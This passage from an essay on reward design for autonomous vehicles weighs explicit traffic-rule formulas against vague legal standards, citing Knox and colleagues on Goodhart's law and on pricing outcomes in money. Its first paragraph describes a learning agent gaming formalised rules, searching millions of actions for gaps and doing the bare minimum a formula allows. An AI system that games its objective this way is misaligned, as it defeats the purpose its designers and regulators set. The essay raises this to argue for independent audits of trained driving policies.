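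The critics also argue that a learning agent can exploit gaps in the rules. Traffic law was written for people who mostly don't search for its gaps, and police and courts can deal with those who do. A learning agent may try millions of actions and keep whichever score well. Knox and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Vague words such as "sufficient" let a court reject behaviour that defeats the purpose of a rule, but once an engineer has replaced the word with a formula, the agent can do the bare minimum that satisfies it.

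Weights can be made explicit too. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome of a drive in money, so that designers could add them up without further weights. For small changes in the risk of death, they point to the value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation put at $11.6 million in 2020. People can dispute that figure as easily as they can dispute a three-second stop. But traffic offences are difficult to price, because the penalties include fines, time lost in court and sometimes prison, and the offence also imposes costs on others.

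The supporters have the better argument about individual rules, if the designer publishes the predicates and thresholds along with the formulas. A citizen doesn't need to read temporal logic to object to a three-second stop or a following distance of 11 m at 108 km/h. The critics are right about the combined reward, because its behaviour depends on how the parts interact. The stop-sign example shows that a rule can produce a ranking almost nobody would accept, even if a reader accepts every number in it. A manufacturer seeking approval should therefore have to submit the trained policy's drives as well as its rules, and the auditor should choose the situations.
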